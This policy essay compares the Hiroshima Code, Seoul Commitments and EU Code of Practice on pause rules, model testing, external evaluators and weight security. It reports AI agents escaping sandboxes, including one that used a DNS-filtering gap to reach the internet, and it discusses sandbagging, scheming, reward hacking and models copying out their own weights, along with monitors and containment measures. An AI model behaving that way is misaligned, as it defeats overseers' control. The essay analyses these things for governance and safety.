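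A developer that wants to keep its Seoul promise or follow the EU Code needs to settle such details in advance. The invented developer could decide, for example, that after a bad result its safety team may run the model on computers with no internet connection but nobody may train it further. It also needs a way to carry out the decision quickly. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

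The EU rule also depends on when developers check their models. During training, signatories may rely on the lighter checks at their trigger points. If the hypothetical developer runs one after every 10^25 operations, a dangerous capability that appears at 1.1 × 10^25 could go unnoticed until 2 × 10^25, and until then the developer may not know that the strict duty to stop applies.

The EU Code is more specific about remedies after release. Signatories will restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary". The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall brings back or disables a system that people already have. For the invented developer's closed-weight model, withdrawal would mean refusing new customers, and recall would mean switching the model off for existing ones. The company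 can do both from its own servers, but it should make sure its contracts allow this, because a hospital or bank that has built software on the model would object to a sudden shutdown.

The Seoul commitments do not mention withdrawal or recall, and no sentence in them explicitly requires a company to shut down a released model. However, paragraph IV covers processes for any model whose risk meets a threshold, and continuing to serve a released model is arguably a way of deploying it. A company could therefore hardly leave an intolerably dangerous model online and claim to have kept the commitments. Under Hiroshima action 2, organisations should monitor for new risks after deployment and take "appropriate action".

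### How companies have changed their stopping rules

METR lists conditions for halting development among the common elements of company frameworks. The conditions have changed considerably at two of the leading companies.

Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, the company could release a model only if its risk after mitigation was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced these fixed cut-offs with a judgment about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also reserved the right to adjust its requirements, after publicly acknowledging the change, if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

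In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally promised to pause training if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place. In version 3.0, released in February 2026, it withdrew its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic argues that its commitment to scaling safely has not changed and that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might make a pause like OpenAI's necessary.

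Whether such changes break the Seoul promises depends on how one reads a sentence in the preamble, which says the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" may evolve if they publish the changes and their reasons. The promise to stop is in paragraph IV, so a company could argue that it may weaken even this promise if it publicly explains why. The sentence could also be read more narrowly, as letting companies change their methods, such as by adopting a better way of testing for a threshold, but not the promise to stop. The broader reading would defeat much of the text's purpose, but the wording makes it hard to dismiss.

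Neither paragraph IV nor Measure 4.2 of the EU Code makes an exception for what rivals do. Under Measure 4.2, the decision depends on whether the risks from the signatory's own model are acceptable. A signatory could argue that its model adds little danger because a similar one is already available, but it would have to make that case to the AI Office. It may revise its tiers and its framework, but it remains bound by Measure 4.2 unless it stops being a signatory.

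In August 2026, OpenAI announced another revision of its framework to bring together safeguards for training and release. Axios noted that most of the existing document dates from 2023, when many of its concerns were theoretical. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal could be stricter than a threshold because it applies before a model has shown any particular dangerous capability. However, OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration, and under its guidelines a developer would presumably still judge its own case.

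### The pause of September 2026

An incident that same month tested this idea. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent was being trained to search for information using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

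Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

OpenAI said it paused because its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a hole in the network controls. OpenAI did not say that the model had crossed a threshold. IANS quotes the company as promising to stay paused until it had confirmed the repair and carried out more red-teaming.

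The Hiroshima Code would not have required the pause. Under the Code, an organisation should address the vulnerabilities it finds, and OpenAI could have done that by repairing the filter and restarting the run. A single exchange with a chatbot is weak evidence of a "substantial" risk, although one could argue that training a model that escapes its restrictions poses one. OpenAI would have decided whether it did.

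Whether Seoul required OpenAI to pause depends on what had kept the risk below the company's thresholds. OpenAI had placed Astra at its Critical level on 1 September, so it needed adequate safeguards during the model's development. If those safeguards depended on isolation from the internet, a hole in the isolation meant that OpenAI could no longer assume the remaining risk was low enough, and Paragraph IV would have required it to reassess before continuing. This supports pausing work on Astra and any model with similar capabilities, but Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the model that got out only as a research model. The Seoul promise to stop would not have applied to a model below every threshold.

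The EU Code provides the strongest case for a pause, but when it applies is unclear. It covers the development of models that a company intends to place on the EU market, so a research model that nobody plans to sell may fall outside the AI Act. OpenAI's public summary covers internal models in some cases, where the risk comes from the models circumventing oversight. An agent that gets around a network restriction seems a good example.

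If the Code did apply, OpenAI could continue development only while it judged the risk acceptable. Loss of control is a specified risk, and the safety margin has to allow for safeguards being circumvented. Once a central assumption behind its judgement had failed, OpenAI had to reassess the risk before continuing the affected run. It could have done this in a day if its other safeguards were strong enough. The Code did not require it to take 11 days or to halt every tool-using job on its most capable models. A broad halt was justified if those jobs shared the same network controls, but an outsider could not have known from the Code whether they did.

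None of the three texts clearly required the pause that took place. The EU Code probably required OpenAI to stop the first training run, if it covered the model, and the Seoul Commitments may have too. OpenAI chose the scope and length of the rest of the pause.

### Should developers set their own limits?

Developers have good reasons to want to set their own limits. They know their models best and see the test results first. The right limit also depends on details that differ between companies, such as who can use a model and whether its weights are public. Knowledge also changes quickly, and a government that had fixed detailed capability limits in 2023 would have based them on theoretical scenarios that OpenAI is now replacing. Anna Makanju, an OpenAI vice-president, welcomed the Seoul text partly for its emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science" (UK government, *Historic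 first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*).

The main objection is that a company can change a limit when keeping to it becomes expensive. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough work for a business that loses money if they decide it isn't. OpenAI's leadership, for example, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

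Companies do sometimes hold back a model despite the commercial disadvantage. On 28 September 2026, during the pause, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. The delay is evidence that an internal limit can work, but weaker evidence that the limit will hold next time, when a rival may be about to release a better model.

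Suppose the invented developer, after seeing the score of 56%, raises the boundary of its third cyber tier from 60% to 70%, which leaves room for a generous safety margin and a general release in March. Under the Hiroshima Code, it would have had no boundary to raise. Under Seoul, it should tell the public about the change and the reasons for it, and critics can then compare the dates. Under the EU Code, it must explain the change to the AI Office and justify 70% as an appropriate limit. It might have a good reason, such as evidence that the simulated attacks were much easier than real ones. If its only reason is the launch date, the AI Office has grounds to object.

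However, the AI Office has no official figure to compare with the developer's 70%. If another signatory used different attacks and set its boundary at 40%, it would be hard to tell which company was more cautious. Shared government thresholds, which the countries at Seoul had planned, would make that comparison easier.

Some of the strongest supporters of voluntary limits have also wanted governments involved. Yoshua Bengio, who later helped write the EU Code, welcomed the Seoul companies' promise to halt dangerous models but told the UK government that regulation would have to accompany it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after the Hugging Face attack, called for government measures to change developers' incentives and make it easier to monitor and coordinate the pace of development. If one company stops, it alone bears the disadvantage, because none of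 the three texts requires its competitors to wait.

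## Testing models before and after release

Developers use test results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold, so a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. All three texts call for tests by the developer's own staff and by outsiders, and mention red-teaming. Only the EU Code sets standards for how well developers must test.

### What counts as a test

| | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments | EU Code |
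|---|---|---|---|
| When | At several checkpoints, particularly before release | Before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Light checks throughout, and a full evaluation at least before release |
| Methods | A combination, such as red-teaming | Red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" | State-of-the-art methods suited to each systemic risk, plus open-ended testing |
| Setting | Secure environments | Not specified | Similar to the model's expected use |
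| Quality of the tests | Not specified | Not specified | Validity, reproducibility and serious effort to draw out the model's capabilities |
| Outsiders | Independent external testing | External red-teaming, with results considered "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators for each systemic risk, with two exceptions |

In the preamble to the Seoul commitments, as AGORA reproduces it, companies commit to external red-teaming without qualification, but under paragraph I they should consider external results only "as appropriate". A company therefore has to let outsiders attack its models but has some freedom to decide how much weight to give their findings.

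The G7 did not explain what makes a testing environment secure. In 2023 the main worry was probably that somebody might steal an unreleased model during a test. Since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, a secure environment also has to prevent the model from getting out. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes containing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research. Isolation makes some tests less realistic, though, because testers can't observe how the model would behave with internet access.

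Suppose two employees of the invented developer spend three afternoons trying to persuade the finished model, with all its filters on, to help with a cyber-attack. The model refuses every time. Under the Seoul commitments, this counts as internal red-teaming, and the company still needs some external red-teaming. Under the Hiroshima Code, it is one method used at one checkpoint, so the developer should add other methods, earlier tests and an independent tester. Neither text has a rule against hurried or half-hearted testing.

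The three afternoons would count for very little under the EU Code. Samwald and colleagues require "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts:

- Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as possible within the test. The developer can show this with large samples, repeated runs and proof that the test questions were not in the training data.
- External validity means that the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test.
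- Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The developer's test of 100 simulated attacks, on which the model scored 56%, is a much better start. Its main weakness is probably external validity, because real networks have staff who notice intruders. The developer should document such differences and could vary the simulated networks to see whether the score changes.

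Signatories must also work hard at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. At a minimum, their testers must be as skilled as the attackers in the relevant risk scenario and give the model the tools that customers are likely to give it. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

Elicitation can change the result considerably. Suppose an engineer reads the 44 attacks that the model failed to complete and finds that it refused to attempt six and that a software fault cut short another three. If the model could have completed all nine, its score would be 65%, above the 60% boundary of the developer's third cyber tier. Under the Code, developers should budget for this kind of inspection and, where appropriate, give testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained without the usual refusals.

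If the decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, such as a filter, the developer must test that safeguard too, including against people who try to defeat it. The developer needs strong evidence that the safeguard works if the model would be dangerous without it.

Under the EU Code, the testing team should also combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Indicative qualifications include a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of directly relevant work. Testers need enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them. They also need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A ten-day test would not automatically break the Code, but the developer would need a good reason for it.

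For each relevant evaluation, the Model Report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which give the AI Office a simple way to spot poor work. The AI Office can also ask for more samples. For example, if the model refused in three of five samples from a cyber test, a reader would have reason to doubt the score.

### When outsiders have to test the model

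The EU Code requires both the developer and qualified independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk. The external tests must meet the same standards as the developer's, and the evaluators must have adequate access, information and time. The invented developer would need external tests for at least the four specified risks, though one organisation could cover several of them if it had the expertise.

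The glossary defines "independent external" strictly. The evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, its subsidiaries or its associates, and must be free to reach its own conclusions. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. The definition does not mention payment, so an evaluator can probably charge a fee, but one that earns most of its income from a single developer would have trouble qualifying.

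A developer needs no external evaluator for a risk if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. The same applies if the developer fails to find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying the evaluators it identifies.

The second exception is hard to use at the last minute. If the invented developer wants results by Friday 12 February 2027, so that it has two weeks to act on them, an evaluation lasting 20 working days has to begin on 18 January. A call for evaluators that stays open for 20 working days and closes the Friday before has to open by 17 December 2026, allowing for Christmas Day and New Year's Day. Even this schedule leaves no time to choose an evaluator and negotiate a contract. A developer that starts looking in late January and finds every evaluator busy has not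 made the early search that the exception requires.

The text also does not mention cost, so a search that finds only expensive evaluators would not clearly count as failed. Small and medium-sized companies can, however, ask the AI Office for support.

A developer that looks for external evaluators and fails to find any must justify their absence in its Model Report and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The hypothetical developer would then find it difficult to remove the five points that its cyber safety margin includes for its own staff's weaker testing.

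The other two texts have no such exceptions because their duties are looser. A company that signed the Seoul commitments needs some external red-teaming, but it could use the same consultants every year or a firm in which it owns shares. Under the Hiroshima code, external testing should be independent, but the G7 did not define "independent".

### A minor update of the invented model

Developers update their models often, and new external tests for every small change would be slow. The EU Code's exemption for similarly safe models is meant for such cases. It applies separately to each risk. The Code treats each version as a separate model for this purpose, so a developer can compare an update with an earlier version.

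Suppose an update in June 2027 makes the model better at working with spreadsheets. For each risk, the developer goes through four steps:

1. It chooses a safe reference model. The March version qualifies if it has completed the full risk assessment, its risks were acceptable and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the Code assumes for a company's own models, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.
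2. It repeats the search for risks and asks whether the update creates any materially different scenario.
3. It runs both versions on light but state-of-the-art benchmarks. The update's scores must all be equal or lower, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a small rise in capability that does not materially increase the risk.
4. It looks for any other known difference, for instance in the model's tools or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

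The third step is the hardest. Suppose the March version solves 48% of 400 short hacking problems and the update solves 49.5%. The standard error of each score is about 2.5 percentage points, so the difference may be chance. But the test is too small to rule out a real improvement of several points, and the Code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. The developer could reduce the uncertainty by running both versions repeatedly on the same problems. It has less justification for dismissing a small gain than most companies would, because the March model was already close to the third cyber tier.

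Now suppose the June update also lets the model work on its own for eight hours instead of one. The results might look like this:

| Risk | Better spreadsheets only | Better spreadsheets and longer independent work |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Similarly safe | Probably similarly safe |
| Cyber offence | Similarly safe, if larger tests confirm the scores | Not similarly safe: long attacks become practical |
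| Loss of control | Similarly safe | Not similarly safe: staff see less of what the model does |
| Harmful manipulation | Similarly safe | Probably similarly safe |
| Discrimination in recruitment, if the developer identified it | Doubtful: recruiters could rank thousands of applicants in one file | Doubtful, for the same reason |

With the longer working time, the developer needs outside evaluators for cyber offence and loss of control but probably not for CBRN or manipulation. The row on discrimination shows that a change nobody thinks of as dangerous can still alter a scenario.

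If the update meets the criteria for a risk, the developer does not have to pay for external evaluators before release or give external evaluators free access afterwards. If it meets them for every identified risk, the developer also does not have to send the AI Office a new Model Report every six months. The developer must still do its own share of the testing and explain in the Model Report how the update met the criteria.

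The exemption can lapse. If a serious attack in September shows that the March version was more dangerous than the developer thought, that version may no longer be a safe reference model. The developer would then have six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. The developer would also be wise to keep comparing later updates with the March version, because ten negligible gains could add up to a substantial one if each update were compared only with the one before.

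Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul Commitments include such a test. The Hiroshima Code lets a developer scale its testing to the risk without showing anyone the comparison. The Seoul companies promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including after updates, but each company decides how much testing an update needs.

### Monitoring and outside researchers after release

All three texts account for problems that testers miss and people find after a model is released. The Hiroshima Code and the EU Code call for monitoring after release. The Seoul companies did not explicitly promise monitoring, but under paragraph V they should have processes for checking that their safeguards remain adequate.

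The EU Code requires the developer to monitor its model to learn whether the model's risks could have become unacceptable and whether its Model Report needs an update. The developer must consider 11 example methods but does not have to use them all. They include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, searches of known malware and public forums, and regular conversations with affected people. If the developer also sells its own chatbot or coding tool built on the model, it must monitor the model there too.

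Bug bounties are one area where the Seoul text is arguably the strictest. The G7 only encourages organisations to consider them. In the EU Code they are one of the 11 examples, and a separate security measure calls for bounties on publicly accessible systems. The Seoul companies promised to "incentivize" outsiders to find and report issues and vulnerabilities, so they should offer some reward, not just an email address for complaints. They could pay people who find a way past a model's safeguards, though public recognition would probably also meet the commitment.

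The EU Code goes furthest on access. After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question;
- that version's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, if one is available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought if available.

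The signatory must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, and it may give fewer people access to the less protected version. It can provide access through its own servers without releasing the weights. It may look at the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it may not train its models on their tests without permission.

The same measure protects evaluators from legal and technical retaliation, such as a lawsuit or a closed account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service without permission, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure. Under that procedure, the developer can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

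Under the EU Code, if an approved researcher finds a prompt that gets past the invented model's cyber safeguards, the developer has six weeks to fix the problem and cannot close the researcher's account in retaliation. A hobbyist who finds the same prompt with an ordinary account has less protection, because the Code's promise covers "the independent external evaluators" and nobody has selected the hobbyist as one. Hiroshima is a little more generous to hobbyists in that ways of reporting vulnerabilities should, where appropriate, be open to "a diverse set of stakeholders". But neither Hiroshima nor Seoul includes a promise not to sue.

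### External testing in practice

The largest developers already used outside testers before 2026, but often late and for a narrow purpose. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for scheming (covertly working against their developers), argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the finished model cannot check those controls.

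Only some external work involves testing a model. OpenAI has also had outsiders review its methods and asked experts to try its models on real tasks from their fields. METR lists an independent pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and a three-week attempt by one staff member to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. The attempt found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed no catastrophic risk from automating AI research. Such a review can expose a bad argument, but it would not by itself meet the EU requirement that outsiders conduct model evaluations.

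METR got closer to the EU standard in a pilot that began in February 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Meta took part even though it has refused to sign the EU Code.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. The team has six members, according to Сизов's Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic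 cannot veto what they publish but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave the first results, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. That sounds broader than the categories described in October. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

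A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic to explain the redactions in METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information could help other developers move faster. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

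OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for its six-week pilot. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can see raw chains of thought and at least one internal model, but it may not publish results on internal-only models. OpenAI approves the staff and can request redactions, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings.

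Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

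That criticism concerns Altman's promise of employee-like access, which none of the three texts requires. An evaluator can test a model for offensive cyber capabilities without reading staff messages, and a team with full access to a company could study its practices for months without conducting an evaluation that counts under the EU Code.

### Which texts the new arrangements satisfy

The embedded programmes mostly concern one of the EU's four specified risks:

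| Company and assessor | Work | Closest specified risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Assesses Anthropic's models, safety practices and incidents | Mainly loss of control |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Investigates whether models try to subvert oversight during training, testing and internal use | Loss of control |
| OpenAI and METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and plans to test its monitoring | Loss of control |
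| OpenAI and Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) | Loss of control, possibly manipulation |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models to find problems in training | Loss of control |

Where outsiders attack the models, as Apollo plans to do, the arrangements comfortably meet the Seoul promise of external red-teaming. The companies' announcements also partly meet paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, under which they explain how outsiders take part in risk assessment. Access during training fits the Hiroshima code clearly better than a single test before release, since the G7 asked for several checkpoints. Both companies still need to pay attention to risks such as bias and privacy, but the code does not require an outsider to test every risk.

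Under the EU Code, the arrangements could count towards external evaluation for loss of control if the assessors test the version that goes on the market, or one close enough to it. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks are both longer than the 20-day example. Transluce's pilot is less certain to count because its main task is to review OpenAI's tests. Transluce may also run some of its own tests on the models, which would be better evidence.

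None of OpenAI's four pilots is aimed at CBRN or cyber offence. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, which will red-team its models. Both companies may have other evaluators for the remaining risks, so these arrangements do not show that either breaches the Code.

Evaluators' independence also needs checking case by case. Transluce refuses payment and has editorial control, which supports its claim to independence, though the Code's rule against a developer storing or analysing test runs without permission matters more when evaluators work on the developer's own devices. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture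 on embedded evaluation* (2026). If any of Anthropic's money paid for Accenture's evaluators, the AI Office would have good reason to ask whether they depended on Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

The EU Code has a separate duty to give evaluators free access after release. A few negotiated partnerships do not clearly fulfil it, because evaluators should be able to apply under published criteria. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. The Code allows a delay within its 30-day limit, but permanently redacting a finding about a released model would be hard to justify if the evaluator was admitted under this measure.

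Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. The EU Code partly addresses this by requiring the developer to tell the AI Office whether and how external evaluators influenced its decision to proceed. If the invented developer brought in Apollo on the same terms as OpenAI, it would have to explain this for loss of control and would still need to find evaluators for the other three specified risks before March.

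## Securing model weights

A developer can test a model thoroughly and restrict its release, but both efforts fail if somebody steals the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a thief could run the model, potentially without any of its safeguards, and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that make companies careful.

The three texts describe the duty to secure model weights in similar words. Under Hiroshima action 6, organisations should invest in "physical security, cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards". Under the Seoul commitments, companies promised to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect their unreleased weights. Signatories of the EU Code commit to adequate cybersecurity for their models and physical infrastructure, including protection against insiders. But an auditor would do very different work under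 each text.

### What an auditor could check

Under Action 6 of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 expects organisations to assess their cybersecurity risks, keep weights in a secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities, review their security regularly and run a programme to detect insider threats. An auditor could ask for the risk assessment, the list of people with access to the weights and the date of the last security review.

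Judging whether these measures were good enough would be harder, because the G7's main standards are "robust" and "appropriate". The standard for the insider programme is more useful: it should be consistent with how the organisation protects its most valuable trade secrets. A company that lets ten people see its chip designs but 500 download its weights would fall short. Because the standard is relative, a company could still meet it while protecting all its secrets badly.

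The Seoul text gives an auditor less to check. A company can show that it has invested in security by producing a budget, regardless of what the spending achieved. Paragraph III, in the copy held by AGORA, is more demanding because the companies promised to explain how they will keep risks within their thresholds, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". An auditor could check whether the published framework describes such controls and whether the company uses them. The Seoul text does not mention physical security or vulnerability management.

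Suppose that in January 2027 an engineer at the invented developer copies the unreleased weights onto a portable drive to work on them at home, and nobody notices for a month. Under the Hiroshima Code, the auditor could say that the weights had left their secure environment. Under Seoul, the auditor would have to argue that controls that allow this are not robust. Under the EU Code, the auditor could cite the drive's absence from the register of devices that hold the weights, the lack of an alert when the engineer made the copy and, if the drive was unencrypted, the lack of encryption. The engineer's good intentions would not matter under the EU Code, because its definition of insider threats includes accidental leaks.

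### Which attackers the EU Code covers

Under Measure 6.1 of the EU Code, a signatory must first state which attackers its security should stop. Samwald and colleagues call this the Security Goal. It must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and any "other expected threat actors", and take into account the current and expected capabilities of the signatory's models.

The glossary describes the minimum outside attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

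This definition closely follows *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. The report sorts attackers into five classes and matches each class with a security level, from SL1 to SL5, that describes the protection needed to stop those attackers.

| RAND class | Attackers | Time | Budget | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
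| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states |

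The EU Code's minimum is OC3, with amounts in euros instead of dollars. The Code defines insiders separately and includes AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. Neither the Hiroshima Code nor the Seoul Commitments defines an insider, and most readers in 2023 and 2024 would probably have thought only of people. A company that vets its staff but never checks what its own AI agents can access could therefore satisfy the Hiroshima and Seoul texts as usually understood, but not the EU Code.

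The invented developer must decide whether to include states in its Security Goal. It can leave them out only if it does not expect them to attack. That would be difficult to defend for a model that completes 56% of simulated attacks on well-guarded networks, since foreign intelligence agencies would find such a model useful. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year. But the developer has a reason to leave states out, because if it names them, it must have security that can stop them. The AI Office can question the choice, since the developer must describe its Security Goal in the Model Report.

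### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 of the EU Code contains 25 security objectives in five groups and lists at least one measure that achieves each objective. The table gives one example from each group and a check that an auditor could make at the invented developer.

| Group | Example of an objective | Listed measure | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General security | Make staff harder to trick | Email filters for phishing attempts | Send a harmless test email |
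| Protection of unreleased weights | Account for every stored copy | A secure register of all devices and locations | Search for copies missing from the register |
| Hardened interfaces | Make it harder to extract the weights | Limits on the rate of output | Calculate how long a theft would take |
| Insider threats | Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes around models | Try to reach the internet from inside one |
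| Assurance | Detect suspicious activity | Detection tools on all networks and devices | Stage a mock intrusion and see who responds |

Limiting the rate of output is effective because weights are very large files. If a developer's weights fill one terabyte and an interface can send at most 100 kilobytes a second, an attacker would need about 116 days to copy them through that interface, which gives the security team time to notice.

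A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, one listed measure for protecting stored weights is to keep the encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer. A developer whose cloud provider keeps keys in separate hardened machines can use those instead. The developer does not need permission in advance, but it must explain in the Model Report how the alternative achieves the objective.

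Signatories may also introduce the measures in stages as a model becomes more capable. For example, a developer could protect a version saved after a tenth of the training less strictly than the finished model. Delay makes sense for the most expensive measures, such as confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield weights even while a model is running. Postponing the register of copies would be riskier, since an unrecorded copy may be hard to find later.

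The EU Code lists independent security reviews among its measures, but their stated purpose is to check a company's security "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a large company with a strong security team could argue that it needs none. A company that does commission a review must include any available report in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality. The Hiroshima Code calls for regular reviews without specifying who should conduct them, and the Seoul Commitments do not require an outside security review.

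### Open weights and weaker models

The EU security duties for a model end when the company securely deletes the weights or publishes them for anyone to download. Taking the model off the market does not end these duties. If the invented developer stops selling its March model in 2029 but keeps the weights on a server, it still has to protect them.

The risks must still be acceptable after a company publishes the weights, which it can never take back, so publishing is not an easy way to avoid the cost of securing them.

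The EU Code also exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one available for free. The exemption could apply to the invented developer's model within a year or two of its launch, if a rival publishes the weights of a stronger one.

The Code does not specify how to compare two models with different strengths. Suppose another company releases an open model that is better than the developer's at mathematics and programming but worse at biology. A terrorist group might still prefer the developer's model. Signatories accept that they should interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so the safer reading is that the exemption applies only if the open model is at least as good in every capability that matters for such risks.

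The comparison also applies to each version of a model separately, so a version with extra hacking tools may need protection even when the standard version does not.

The Code cannot remove the AI Act's cybersecurity duty, so even an exempt model remains subject to it. Its developer would need to be able to explain why light protection is adequate.

The Seoul text implies similar limits. Its security promises concern "unreleased" weights, so they no longer apply once a company publishes the weights. A model weaker than a freely available one would usually also be weaker than the most advanced models, so it would not count as frontier AI.

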